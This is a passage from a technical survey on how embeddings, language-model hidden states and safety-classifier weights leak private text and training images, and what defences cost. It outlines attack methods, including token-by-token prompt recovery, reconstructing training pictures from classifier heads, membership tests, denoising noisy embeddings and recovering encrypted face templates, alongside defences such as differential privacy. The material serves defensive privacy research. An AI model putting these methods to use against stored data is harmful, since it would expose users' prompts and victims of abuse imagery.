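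Every attack the paper lists requires access to the encoder or some leaked text with its embeddings, but an attacker with neither can still learn something. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown encoder without matched pairs or access to that encoder, then extracted information about the underlying texts. A platform therefore cannot rely on keeping its encoder secret to protect the underlying texts.

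### Classifiers that read a language model's internal states

Some safety classifiers have no encoder of their own and instead use a language model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a prompt. Researchers have trained small classifiers on these states to detect harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety rules, and factual errors. The language model serves as the encoder, and the small classifier is the classification head. As with embeddings, storing these states to train or audit a classifier raises the question of what can be recovered from them.

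*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) considers an outside safety auditor who is allowed to see a model's internal states but not its users' prompts, and who secretly keeps the states and tries to reconstruct the prompts. With white-box access, the attacker searches for input vectors that reproduce the stolen states, then finds the nearest real tokens. The researchers tried this on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, using Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 32 layers.

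| Layer the states came from | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56.0 |

The attack also works on text far longer than anyone has recovered from a single embedding. The researchers recovered a medical question of 4,112 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, from the middle layer of Llama 3 with an F1 score of 86.9. They recovered none of the long prompts perfectly from that model, and some errors changed the meaning, such as "friend" becoming "boyfriend" in a prompt about mental health. But they recovered 40% to 64% of long coding prompts without error from a model specialised in coding.

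Dong and colleagues also tested a black-box attack that doesn't need the model's weights, which an auditor may not have. The attacker can only obtain the states for their own text, and trains a translation model to turn states back into words. The attack recovered 61% of prompts exactly when they averaged 26 tokens and resembled the training data. For prompts from another dataset that averaged 89 tokens, the figure was 13%, and at 177 tokens it was zero, though many words were still right. The attack also did worse on unfamiliar subjects. After training on general instructions, the attack on a larger model scored 90.8 on long mental-health prompts but only 60.4 on coding prompts. It also tended to drop whole sentences, so an attacker could miss the important one.

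Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, give a strong reason to doubt that a classifier is safer if it reads a deeper layer, even though the table seems to suggest it is. In models of this type, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker can therefore try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then keep that token and do the same for the second.

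This is a dictionary attack that recovers one token at a time. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million tries, compared with about 10⁹⁴ for trying whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds each on average, and the time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. The low scores at deep layers in the table are therefore probably due more to Dong and colleagues' search method, which recovers all the tokens at once, than to any loss of information.

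Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a slower version on GPT-2's last layer. They recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% after doubling the number of search steps and checking five times as many candidate tokens. Most of the errors were in common words such as articles and prepositions, and content words were recovered almost perfectly. An attacker can check the result without the original text, because the mismatch with the stolen states jumps by about ten orders of magnitude after a wrong token.

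The attacks that recover text token by token need the hidden state at every position. Many classifiers read only the last position's state, or an average over all positions, and a platform may store just that one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost never give the same last state, so in principle the last state alone identifies the whole prompt. They leave open how to recover the text from it efficiently.

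The proof also assumes the states are exact numbers, but computers round them. A Llama 3 state has 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits. A token from that model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so once arbitrary strings are longer than about 7,700 tokens, some of them must share a state. Chat messages are far shorter than that. For a single stored vector, the results on ordinary text embeddings are a better guide than the near-perfect recovery from full states.

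### Why short text leaks more exactly than pictures

If the encoder is public, an attacker could realistically recover a message of 10 to 30 tokens exactly from its embedding. A message that short contains little enough information for one embedding to hold all of it. Text is also made of discrete tokens, each of which is either right or wrong, whereas attacks on image embeddings produce approximations, because an image can have small errors in many pixels and still look right.

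Attackers who reconstruct text can also check a guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. Two different texts so rarely share an embedding that a similarity of exactly 1 confirms the guess. A lower similarity is much weaker evidence. In the example of the glass artist, the second guess scored 0.99 with the wrong birthday and the wrong town. For images, even a match is weak evidence, because a picture of meaningless noise can match a stolen CLIP embedding.

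A name, school or street takes up only a few tokens but can identify a child. An attacker who recovers just one of these may learn enough to identify the victim, while the gist of the chat without them reveals little about who the victim is. Morris and colleagues measured the recovery of names but not addresses. The town in their artist example was recovered in full, as was St. Lucie in the Enron email, so there is no reason to expect addresses to be safer.

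Long text is somewhat harder to recover from its embedding, but only when one vector represents the whole document. Platforms that embed each message of a conversation separately, as Roblox does, store the conversation as embeddings of short texts, which are the easiest to recover.

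## Do a classifier's weights reveal the images it was trained on?

A platform could train a detector on embeddings of flagged pictures, delete the embeddings and publish only the detector. The detector would still contain some information about the embeddings, because training computes the weights of its classification head from them.

The simplest kind of head shows this exactly. It has one weight for each number in the embedding, and it scores a picture by w · x, the sum of each weight times the matching number. If the weights start at zero, every training step adds a small multiple of each training embedding, positive for flagged pictures and negative for harmless ones. However long training runs, the result has the form

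w = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

where x₁ to xₙ are the training embeddings. If the head had learned from a single picture, its weights would point in exactly the direction of that picture's embedding, and an attacker could treat them as a stolen embedding. With thousands of pictures the weights are a mixture, and an attacker has to separate the pictures out again.

It is much easier to extract information about a classifier's training images with its weights than by querying it as a service. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) adds that deleting a private picture from a website does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

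### A typical picture of the category

In 2016 Yahoo released open_nsfw, a network that scores how unsuitable pictures are for a workplace. Goh (2016), in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*, used an image generator trained on unrelated photographs to look for pictures with extreme scores. The highest-scoring ones were plainly pornographic. The lowest-scoring ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, which Goh attributed to the harmless examples in Yahoo's training set. If he was right, the weights revealed something about the makeup of that set. He did not compare his results with Yahoo's images, so they cannot show whether any generated picture reproduced a training photograph.

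Model inversion usually means searching for the input that scores highest for a chosen class. How much it exposes depends on the class. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical picture of the class is that person's face. A nudity filter's class covers a great many people, so a typical picture shows nobody in particular. A detector trained on many pictures of a few victims would be more like the face recogniser. Even if an image recovered from an abuse detector showed no real child, it would be harmful, and illegal in many countries.

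### Recovering particular training images

In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) tried to recover specific training photographs. Like NVIDIA's filter, their classifiers had a small head on top of a frozen encoder. They trained each head, which had one hidden layer of 500 units, on the embeddings of 100 photographs, 50 from each class. The two tasks were telling animals from plants and fungi, and telling one group of dishes from another. They trained a head for each task on each of four encoders (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and ViT, an image classifier), making eight heads in total. Seven were more than 95% accurate on new pictures, and the eighth was 85% accurate.

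The attack reconstructs candidate embeddings from the head's weights, then inverts them as if they were stolen embeddings. It produced between 25,000 and 50,000 candidates for each head, and inverting one took about half an hour on a graphics card, so the researchers matched each training picture with its nearest candidate and inverted only the 40 closest matches. The published reconstructions therefore cover at most 40% of each training set and were deliberately selected as the best ones.

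Many of those 40 clearly resembled the training photograph in subject and overall appearance. ViT and DINO gave the best pictures. DINOv2 was harder to invert, and the pictures from CLIP often showed the right category but didn't resemble the original photograph. Some of the likeness was lost in the inversion stage. A picture rebuilt from a recovered embedding sometimes looked more like the picture rebuilt from the true embedding than like the original photograph, which suggests that the weights leaked more information than the pictures show.

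The researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs on the same kind of head, much as Goh had done. The images they found were loosely related to the classes but matched the training pictures less closely. The weights evidently contain more information about individual examples than that search can extract.

An attacker could not pick the 40 best matches, because that requires the real training embeddings. Oz and colleagues avoided this requirement for one DINO head. Because good candidates tend to cluster, they grouped 25,000 candidates, averaged each of the 45 largest groups, and inverted the averages. The results again resembled training photographs. For CLIP, they still needed the length of each real embedding for the image generator to work properly, so the CLIP version is not yet a complete attack.

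### Why examples near the boundary leave a trace

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of embeddings on which it is exactly undecided. During training, each example pushes on the weights until the head classifies it correctly by a comfortable distance, and after that its push fades to almost nothing. Examples close to the boundary go on pushing. For a broad class of simple networks, theorists have proved that the weights settle towards a state that satisfies

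θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇θ φ(xᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, φ is the score, and yᵢ is +1 for a flagged example and −1 for a harmless one. The gradient ∇θ φ(xᵢ; θ) is the change in the weights that would raise example i's score fastest. The multiplier λᵢ is zero except for the examples nearest the boundary. An attacker who has θ looks for embeddings and multipliers that make the two sides of the equation equal.

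A head with two weights and no hidden layer is enough to see this. Suppose it learns from one flagged embedding, (1, 1), and one harmless embedding, (1, −1). Training heads towards the smallest weights that score flagged pictures at 1 or more and harmless ones at −1 or less, which are w = (0, 1). The formula gives the same answer with both multipliers equal to ½:

½ (1, 1) − ½ (1, −1) = (0, 1)

Adding a second flagged picture at (0, 3) does not change the weights. Its score is 3, far from the boundary, so its multiplier is zero. Nobody could tell from the trained head that this picture was in the training set.

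So the training images most at risk are the ones that are hardest to classify. Oz and colleagues confirmed this in the classifier heads they trained, where the photographs nearest the decision boundary were reconstructed best. In an abuse detector, the hard cases would presumably include abuse images that look almost innocent and innocent images, such as family photographs from a beach, that look almost like abuse. People whose pictures a company used only as harmless examples would then be exposed too.

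In the small example, a single flagged embedding at (0, 1) would have produced the same weights as the original pair, so an attacker who sees only w = (0, 1) cannot tell which was the training data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for networks with a hidden layer. Two training examples can often be merged into one, or one split into two, and the condition still holds. If the training data leave some directions of the space unused, other sets can satisfy the condition perfectly and lie arbitrarily far from the real data.

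A hundred embeddings cannot span a 768-dimensional space, so the heads that Oz and colleagues attacked are of this kind. The attack still worked, probably because the attacker knows roughly what the data look like. In one experiment, Refael and colleagues started the search from guesses of different scales. Every run satisfied the condition about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the guesses moved away from the true scale of the data. In another, they added a constant to every pixel of the training pictures. After a small shift, the reconstructions looked like vague averages of several pictures, and after a large one, they were unrecognisable.

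False solutions give less protection when the classifier is a head on a public encoder such as CLIP, because anyone can embed ordinary photographs with the encoder, learn what its embeddings look like, and rule out most of the false solutions.

The two teams also seem to disagree about the effect of long training. Refael and colleagues conclude that networks trained for longer are harder to attack, because they satisfy the condition more closely and leave more room for false solutions. Oz and colleagues counted good recoveries from one head during training. The count began to rise after about 1,000 steps and levelled off at about 2,000, while accuracy on new pictures kept improving up to 10,000. Ordinary training was therefore enough to make images recoverable from that head. The theorem may still apply much later in training, or to an attacker who knows nothing about the data.

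### What happens as the training set grows

Each weight gives the attacker one equation, and each training example adds 769 unknowns (768 for its embedding and one for its multiplier). When the unknowns outnumber the equations, the weights cannot determine every example.

| Head on 768-number embeddings | Weights | Training examples at which unknowns match equations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 769 | 1 |
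| One hidden layer of 500 units, as in the attack above | about 385,000 | about 500 |
| A 20-megabyte head, the size of the one in NVIDIA's filter, at 32 bits a weight | about 5 million | about 6,500 |

These limits are rough, because examples far from the boundary add no unknowns, which raises the limits, and many of the equations overlap, which lowers them. But they fit the experimental results. Oz and colleagues had little success against heads with no hidden layer, and suggest that such heads have too few weights. Recovery improved as they added weights to the head and got worse as they added training photographs, up to 2,000. It also depended on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. Earlier work found that the attack does much worse on models trained without it.

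Later work has not extended these attacks to much larger training sets. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) counts equations and unknowns in the same way, and shows that with 100 training examples, reconstructions improve as the network gets wider. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that more samples can be reconstructed, and in better quality, from models trained on fewer samples, and calls the theory incomplete. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) states that all attacks of this family are limited to simple models and a few thousand training examples.

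Nobody appears to have published a test at the scale of a production classifier. One widely used collection for training nudity detectors has more than 700,000 pictures, 350 times the largest set Oz and colleagues tried. By the counting argument, most pictures in a set that size would probably be safe from this particular attack.

This is less reassuring for abuse detection, because examples of a new or rare kind of abuse are scarce. A separate classifier head trained on a few hundred embeddings would be within the range of training-set sizes where the attack has worked. No attack is needed to get the training embeddings of LAION's explicit-content detector, because they are already public.

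The method recovers embeddings rather than pixels, so it should in principle also work on text classifier heads. It might not return readable messages, though, because the recovered embeddings are approximate and the most exact text inversion methods depend on matching an embedding closely.

### Testing whether a picture was in the training set

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a picture tries to find out whether it was in the training set. Hintersdorf and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a cancer model on its patients' records. Someone who confirms that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there and has or had cancer.

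By testing whether an abuse detector was trained on a particular image, an offender could learn that a platform or a hotline had already found it. The same test could help a victim who suspects that a company trained on pictures of her. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that privacy attacks can prove unauthorised use of data.

Golbari and colleagues use the boundary condition to test whether candidate pictures were in the training set. They solve only for the multipliers, so each candidate adds one unknown, whereas reconstruction adds hundreds per picture. Pictures from the training set tend to get large multipliers. The attacker needs the weights and a pool of candidates that contains a fair part of the training set, but does not need to know how the owner trained the model.

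The method was tested on complete image classifiers, each trained on 25,000 small photographs that were hidden in a pool of 80,000. With the threshold set so that no picture from outside the training set was flagged, it identified 1.41% of the training pictures on the standard CIFAR-10 collection, or about 350. On two similar collections it identified 2.47% and 5.26%. The best rival method identified 0.17% on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. These rates are low, but each identification is a confident one. The method has not yet been tested on classifier heads trained on frozen embeddings.

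### What the encoder remembers

A filter built on CLIP may also leak images that CLIP was trained on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of these images in *LeakyCLIP*. Their attack targets the encoder, not a safety classifier, and needs both the weights and the exact caption paired with an image in training. It estimates the image's embedding from the caption, searches for a matching image using a hardened copy of the encoder, and sharpens the result with Stable Diffusion.

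In the paper's latest version, 4.2% of the reconstructions from a 5,000-picture sample of LAION's data counted as "highly similar", meaning they passed four similarity tests at once. For 5,000 face photographs, the figure was 5.68%. These rates are for the most vulnerable of three CLIP models. The largest model's rates were 0.8% for the LAION sample and 1.02% for the face photographs.

Stable Diffusion reached 0.4% on the LAION sample from the captions alone, so some matches occur without CLIP. Without the sharpening step, the LAION figure fell from 4.2% to 1.0%. More than 98% of the test pictures had been in the training data, so there was no sizeable group of unseen pictures for comparison. The researchers describe the faces as identifiable, but none of the four tests checks whether a person or a face-recognition system would recognise them.

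The attack's response to a typing error is better evidence of memorisation. Misspelling one word in the caption lowered a structural similarity score nearly 14 times as much for the highly similar pictures as for the rest, so those pictures seem to depend on the exact wording of their captions.

LeakyCLIP also trained a simple classifier on only the poor reconstructions of face photographs. It judged whether each original had been in CLIP's training data from how closely the reconstruction resembled it. The photographs that weren't in the training data showed the same people as those that were. On 140 test pictures, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.97. AUC is the chance that a random photograph from the training data scores higher than a random one that wasn't in it, so 0.5 is guessing.

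*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) gives strong reasons for caution about such figures. Most earlier studies took members from one collection and non-members from another, and a classifier could tell the collections apart from the captions alone, without using CLIP, with an AUC of 0.98. Gomez trained new CLIP models and drew members and non-members from the same source. On a model trained with 400 million pairs, every published attack he tried performed at about chance. His own attack, which uses the weights, reached 0.534.

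Larger training sets explain much of the fall in the attacks' success. Gomez proved that the average advantage of a training pair over an unseen pair shrinks in proportion to T/N, the number of passes over the data divided by the number of pairs. The AUC of the simplest attack fell from 0.94 with 4 million pairs to 0.63 with 40 million and 0.51 with 400 million.

This does not refute LeakyCLIP, which Gomez did not test. His data also had blurred faces, so it could not show whether CLIP memorises faces. LeakyCLIP's non-members were photographs of the same people, so the usual objection has less force, though pictures that had spread widely enough for LAION to collect them may differ from the others in some way that helps the attack. A test with 140 pictures is weak evidence for a claim of widespread risk, and an independent replication would strengthen it more than a higher score would.

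The T/N ratio, training passes divided by training examples, can be much higher for a small safety head than for CLIP. CLIP was trained for 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs, a ratio below one ten-millionth. The heads that Oz and colleagues attacked were trained for 10,000 passes over 100 pictures, a ratio of 100. Gomez's proof covers only CLIP's kind of training, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect the strongest traces in a head trained for a long time on a few pictures.

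### Why the source of the training data matters

All of this assumes that the maker of a detector knows which images it was trained on. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025) reports on NudeNet, the collection of more than 700,000 pictures mentioned above. The pictures came from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers commonly used the collection to train nudity detectors. In it, the charity found nearly 680 images that it knows or suspects to be child sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful material of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims.

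That is about one picture in a thousand, and the true number may be higher because the charity looked only for abuse images it had seen before. The collection had been available for download since June 2019. More than 250 academic works cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The charity checked 50 of these works and found that 13 used the pictures and 29 used the classifier or model.

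The download site removed the identified images after a notice from the charity, but this did not change the classifiers that people had already trained and copied. The training data included pictures of real abused children, but the classifiers' users had reason to think it was all adult pornography and would have judged the risk of sharing the classifiers on that basis.

No one has published an attempt to recover any of those images from a NudeNet classifier. With 700,000 training pictures, the known reconstruction attacks would probably fail on most of them, but the theory predicts that the few close to the decision boundary are the most recoverable. A membership test would be more practical. An organisation permitted to hold known abuse images could test them on a released detector whose training data are secret. A confident match would be strong evidence that the maker had trained on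 abuse material. No match would mean little, since the best attack described here misses about 95% or more of training images when it allows no false alarms.

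## Which protections reduce the leak, and what do they cost?

A platform that needs to keep embeddings can shorten them, add noise to them, scramble them or encrypt them, and it can refuse to show them to anyone. Researchers usually test a protection by running a known attack with and without it. This can overstate how well the protection works, because the attack was designed for unprotected embeddings. An attacker who knows about the protection can redesign the attack around it and may recover much of the lost content. The studies below report losses in search quality or on ordinary classification tasks, but none measured the effect on an abuse detector.

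### Returning only a score

The most reliable protection is to delete the embedding as soon as the classification head has scored it, since a single score contains too little information to reconstruct a picture or a message. But the platform then can't use the embedding for other purposes, such as finding similar items or training future detectors.

A platform could instead keep the embeddings on a server and reveal only how well a new item matches them. Some face-login systems do this. The server holds an encrypted face embedding of 512 numbers for each user and cannot decrypt it. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered the embeddings anyway, by submitting embeddings of their own and reading the answers. If every list has length 1, the cosine similarity between a query q and the stored embedding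 f is

c = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + q₅₁₂f₅₁₂

Each answer gives one linear equation in the embedding's 512 numbers, so 512 independent queries determine all of them. For example, if a stored embedding has two numbers, and the query (1, 0) returns 0.6 and the query (0, 1) returns 0.8, then the embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the encryption has not hidden it.

A system that answers only "accept" or "reject" slows the attacker down. The attacker tries faces until the system wrongly accepts one, then searches between that face's embedding and a rejected one, halving the gap 20 times, to find a point on the boundary. Each boundary point gives one equation for recovering the embedding. The attack took about 10,400 answers from a system that wrongly accepts one face in 100. That system accepted portraits rebuilt from the recovered embeddings more than 98% of the time. A different system that held another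 photograph of the person accepted them between 25% and 80% of the time.

*How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026), by the same team, reduced the attack to about 50 similarity scores, or about 2,000 yes-or-no answers. The attacker needs only 50 scores when the queries follow the directions in which real face embeddings vary most. Fifty scores cannot determine 512 unrelated numbers, so these embeddings must vary along far fewer than 512 directions. Embeddings of ordinary faces worked nearly as well as specially built queries, needing about 60 scores, so refusing the specially built ones would not help much.

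A safety classifier's score leaks information about the classification head but not about another user's picture, because it compares the attacker's own upload with the head. If the head has no hidden layer and the encoder is public, an attacker can embed 769 of their own pictures, collect the unrounded scores and solve for the head's weights, which are a mixture of the training embeddings. Rounding the scores and capping the number of queries both make this harder, though a cap has to work even against someone with many accounts.

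### Shorter lists and coarser numbers

There is little evidence that shortening an embedding reduces leakage, though it ought to. Elaasar and Lopes found no consistent link between length and leakage across encoders. On reworded instructions, they recovered more of the wording from an encoder with 768-number embeddings than from one with 1,024-number embeddings. The proper test would be to shorten the embeddings of one encoder, which they did not do.

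The evidence on rounding is clearer. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) stored each number in 8 bits and ran Vec2Text, the attack that corrects a guess by embedding it again. They measured text recovery with BLEU, which scores shared short runs of words from 0 to 100, and search quality with nDCG, which is higher when the most relevant results come first, up to 1.

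| Texts | BLEU, full precision | BLEU, 8 bits | nDCG, full precision | nDCG, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate arguments | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Financial questions and answers | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| Medical articles | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Scientific abstracts | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |
| Quora questions | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

Rounding hardly affected search, but the test may overstate the protection because the researchers used the published attack model, which was trained on unrounded embeddings. An attacker who knows about the rounding can round their own training embeddings in the same way. The rounded embeddings still have plenty of room for the text, since 768 numbers at 8 bits take 6,144 bits and a 32-token message takes at most about 480. Rounding also helped least on the short Quora questions, which are the closest of the five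 datasets to chat messages.

For images, the amount of leakage depends heavily on which layer a system exposes. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that, at full precision, faces reconstructed from an earlier layer had a structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, against 0.62 from a later layer. Running the network at lower precision made every reconstruction worse, but only slightly at the earlier layer. In a test on palm prints, reconstructions from a very early layer still showed blurred palm lines when each of the layer's outputs had only 3 bits.

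### Small noise and how attackers remove it

Morris and colleagues, who built Vec2Text, proposed a defence against it. The platform adds a random amount to each number in the embedding, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.01. A typical value in a unit-length embedding of 768 numbers is 0.036. Seputis and Langerak repeated the test on five collections and found the same trend, and 0.01 was the best setting.

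The noise interferes with the attack mainly in the correction loop, which uses the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of the current guess. If the service adds noise to every embedding it returns, both are noisy, and the random part of their difference has a length of about 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one noisy embedding. Once the guess is nearly right, the random part is larger than the real difference, and the corrector starts making changes based on the noise.

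Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, got round this by training a denoiser to clean the embeddings first. Their attacker never sees a clean embedding, so there is no correct answer to train the denoiser on. They used a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If z is the clean embedding, y the noisy one, h the denoiser and d the number of values, then

E‖h(y) − z‖² = E[ ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ² ]

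The left side is the error the attacker wants to reduce. The right side does not contain z. It depends on how far the denoiser moves its input and on div h(y), which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The attacker also needs the noise level σ. If the service adds fresh noise each time, the attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times.

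| Attack on the same encoder, scored by BLEU | Ordinary questions and web text | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 62.5 | 81.1 |
| Vec2Text retrained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Denoising first | 48.8 | 72.2 |

Of these texts, the toxic prompts are the most similar to what a safety system would store, and most of their wording was recovered. Zhang and colleagues' search attack had seemed more tolerant of noise, but it scored only about 1 in this comparison. Varying the noise level from item to item would not make the defence work either, because the denoising attack trained at 0.01 still scored 39.7 on embeddings with noise of 0.02.

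This was a hard case for the attacker. If the encoder is public, as CLIP is, an attacker can compute clean embeddings, add the noise themselves and train a denoiser on the matched pairs. A platform can also weaken its defence by adding fresh noise each time it releases the same item, because averaging 100 noisy copies cuts the noise to a tenth. The platform should add the noise once and keep only that copy.

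Adding more noise weakens the attacks but makes the embeddings less useful. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) tested noise of 0.05 on OpenAI embeddings. The overlap between recovered and original wording (ROUGE-L) fell from 38.2 to 20.6, compared with 12.4 for random vectors. But accuracy fell from 74.5% to 49.5% on a three-way task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With only 200 test sentences, differences of a few points mean little. For example, noise of 0.01 appeared to raise another encoder's accuracy from 63% to 69%.

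When Dong and colleagues gradually reduced the noise added to language models' internal states, the recovered text began to resemble the original before the models became useful again. Their attack also worked despite pruning, rounding and dropout, which deletes some values at random.

### What differential privacy would demand

Differential privacy replaces "the attack got worse" with a guarantee that covers every attack, including ones nobody has invented. A randomised procedure M that releases embeddings satisfies it if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set O of outputs,

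Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means that the released list would have been nearly as likely if the input had been something else entirely. δ is a small allowance for failure. The Gaussian mechanism achieves this, for ε below 1, by adding bell-curve noise to each number with standard deviation

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

Δ is the farthest apart that two inputs can be. Two unit-length embeddings can point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2. Take an embedding of 512 numbers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001:

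1.25/δ = 125,000, and ln(125,000) ≈ 11.74

σ = 2 × √(2 × 11.74) / 0.5 ≈ 2 × 4.845 / 0.5 ≈ 19.4

A typical number in the embedding is 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, so the noise is more than 400 times larger. An attacker who already knew that the embedding was one of two opposite ones would pick the right one about 52% of the time after seeing the noisy version. The platform would do no better, so the noisy embedding is useless for search or scoring. The noise of 0.01 that left search intact is nearly 2,000 times smaller and gives no meaningful guarantee under this definition.

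Researchers therefore often use a weaker version, metric differential privacy, which replaces ε with ε times the distance between the two inputs. Similar messages become hard to tell apart, while very different ones may remain distinguishable. This suits a platform that wants to preserve the topic of a chat but hide its exact wording. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) also train a mask to find the numbers in an embedding that change most when someone deletes sensitive words from a sentence, then add more noise to those numbers. In the table, leakage is how often Vec2Text recovered the sensitive words, and usefulness is the score on a sentence-similarity test.

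| Privacy setting | Leakage, even noise | Usefulness, even noise | Leakage, aimed noise | Usefulness, aimed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 74.3 | 60.1% | 74.3 |
| ε = 20 | 38.2% | 72.5 | 37.0% | 73.3 |
| ε = 10 | 22.3% | 60.7 | 19.3% | 65.3 |
| ε = 5 | 7.4% | 29.3 | 4.3% | 34.1 |

Targeted noise works slightly better than evenly spread noise at every level, but no setting gives both low leakage and full usefulness. The gain was larger on hospital notes at ε = 10, where recovery of the patient's sex fell from 88% to 28% with targeted noise and to 43% with evenly spread noise.

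The measured leakage also depends on the attack. At ε = 5, Vec2Text recovered 4.3% of the sensitive words, but an older, simpler method that only lists likely words recovered 17.6%. Tsai and colleagues did not include an attack that removes the noise first. They also warn that details not on the sensitive list get less protection. If a platform listed only names and cities, a school mascot might still leak.

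Chen and colleagues also tested metric differential privacy. They concluded that none of the defences they tried was effective, but their results suggest that this one was. At every setting the attack scored between about 11 and 13, which is what random vectors scored, and the weakest setting barely reduced accuracy on the classification tasks. The amount of data may explain why the noise stopped the attack but did little harm to classification. A classifier trained on as many as 540,000 noisy examples can average out much of the noise, while the attacker fitted a translation from at most 1,000 pairs. An attacker with more pairs might do better.

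### Noise during training costs much less

The guarantee requires far less noise when the platform releases something computed from many embeddings. The simplest such detector averages all the flagged embeddings and flags new items that are close to the mean. Replacing one of n embeddings moves the mean by at most 2/n, so Δ falls to 2/n and the noise needed for the same guarantee falls to 19.4/n. For 13,000 flagged messages, the size of Roblox's index of removed chat, the noise is about 0.0015 per number, much smaller than a typical embedding value of 0.044. The mean's values are somewhat smaller than 0.044 because the embeddings partly cancel, but the detector would probably still work.

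Training a classification head privately works on the same principle. At each step, the software limits how much any one example can change the weights, sums the changes and adds noise to the total. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this as the dominant defence against recovering training data, but says it often reduces accuracy.

Adding noise distorts the mean most in the classifiers that are most at risk of leaking. With 100 flagged examples, the noise would be 0.19 on each number in the mean, about four times a typical value. Small heads trained on rare material are also the ones that reconstruction attacks have succeeded against.

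Private training's guarantee covers one item at a time, but a victim may appear in many. If a collection holds 50 pictures of one child, the platform has to treat all 50 as a single change, which makes the noise 50 times larger. Private training also does not protect items that arrive after training. Song and Raghunathan point out that it limits what a model reveals about its training examples but does not stop someone from inferring a new input's attributes from its embedding.

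### Training an encoder to hide things

An encoder's maker can train it against a simulated attacker. While the encoder learns its task, a second network tries to read the secret from its embeddings, and the encoder learns to minimise

task error − λ × (simulated attacker's error)

A larger λ hides more information but usually lowers task performance more. Song and Raghunathan tried this on text encoders. It made attacks that recover words about 30% less effective and attacks that identify the author about 80% less effective. Scores on four language tasks barely changed when the encoder hid authorship, but fell more when it hid the words, which a text encoder needs for almost every task.

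A similar conflict limits the method for abuse detection. A detector of child sexual abuse images must detect whether a person is a child and whether the picture is sexual, so its embedding cannot hide that information. The embedding could more plausibly hide who the child is or where the picture was taken, since the detector doesn't need those details.

Adversarial training shows that the encoder can resist one simulated attacker. Someone who later obtains the encoder can train a larger network against it, with no time limit, while the encoder stays fixed. Song and Raghunathan also used attacks from 2020, which predate the methods that recover whole sentences. Only a platform that trains its own encoder can use this defence. A platform that adapts CLIP in this way has to embed its whole collection again, because the encoder has changed.

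### A secret transformation

A platform could multiply every embedding by a secret matrix before storing it. If the matrix is a rotation, the angles and distances between embeddings stay the same, so search works exactly as before and the classification head needs only the matching rotation. A thief who feeds a rotated embedding to an ordinary decoder gets nonsense.

The protection fails once the thief has matched pairs, meaning some items along with their transformed embeddings. The least-squares fit that translates one encoder's embeddings into another's also undoes a secret matrix, because both are linear maps. How many pairs the attacker needs depends on the secret. This is the count for embeddings of 768 numbers, if the attacker can run the encoder:

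- A single scaling factor takes no pairs. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a defence that multiplies embeddings by a secret factor known only to the user. If the factor is one number for the whole list, it changes the length and leaves the direction alone, and an attacker can rescale the list to length 1.
- A secret reordering of the numbers usually takes one pair. If the encoder gives (0.12, −0.05, 0.31) for a picture and the store holds (0.31, 0.12, −0.05), the attacker can read off where each number went.
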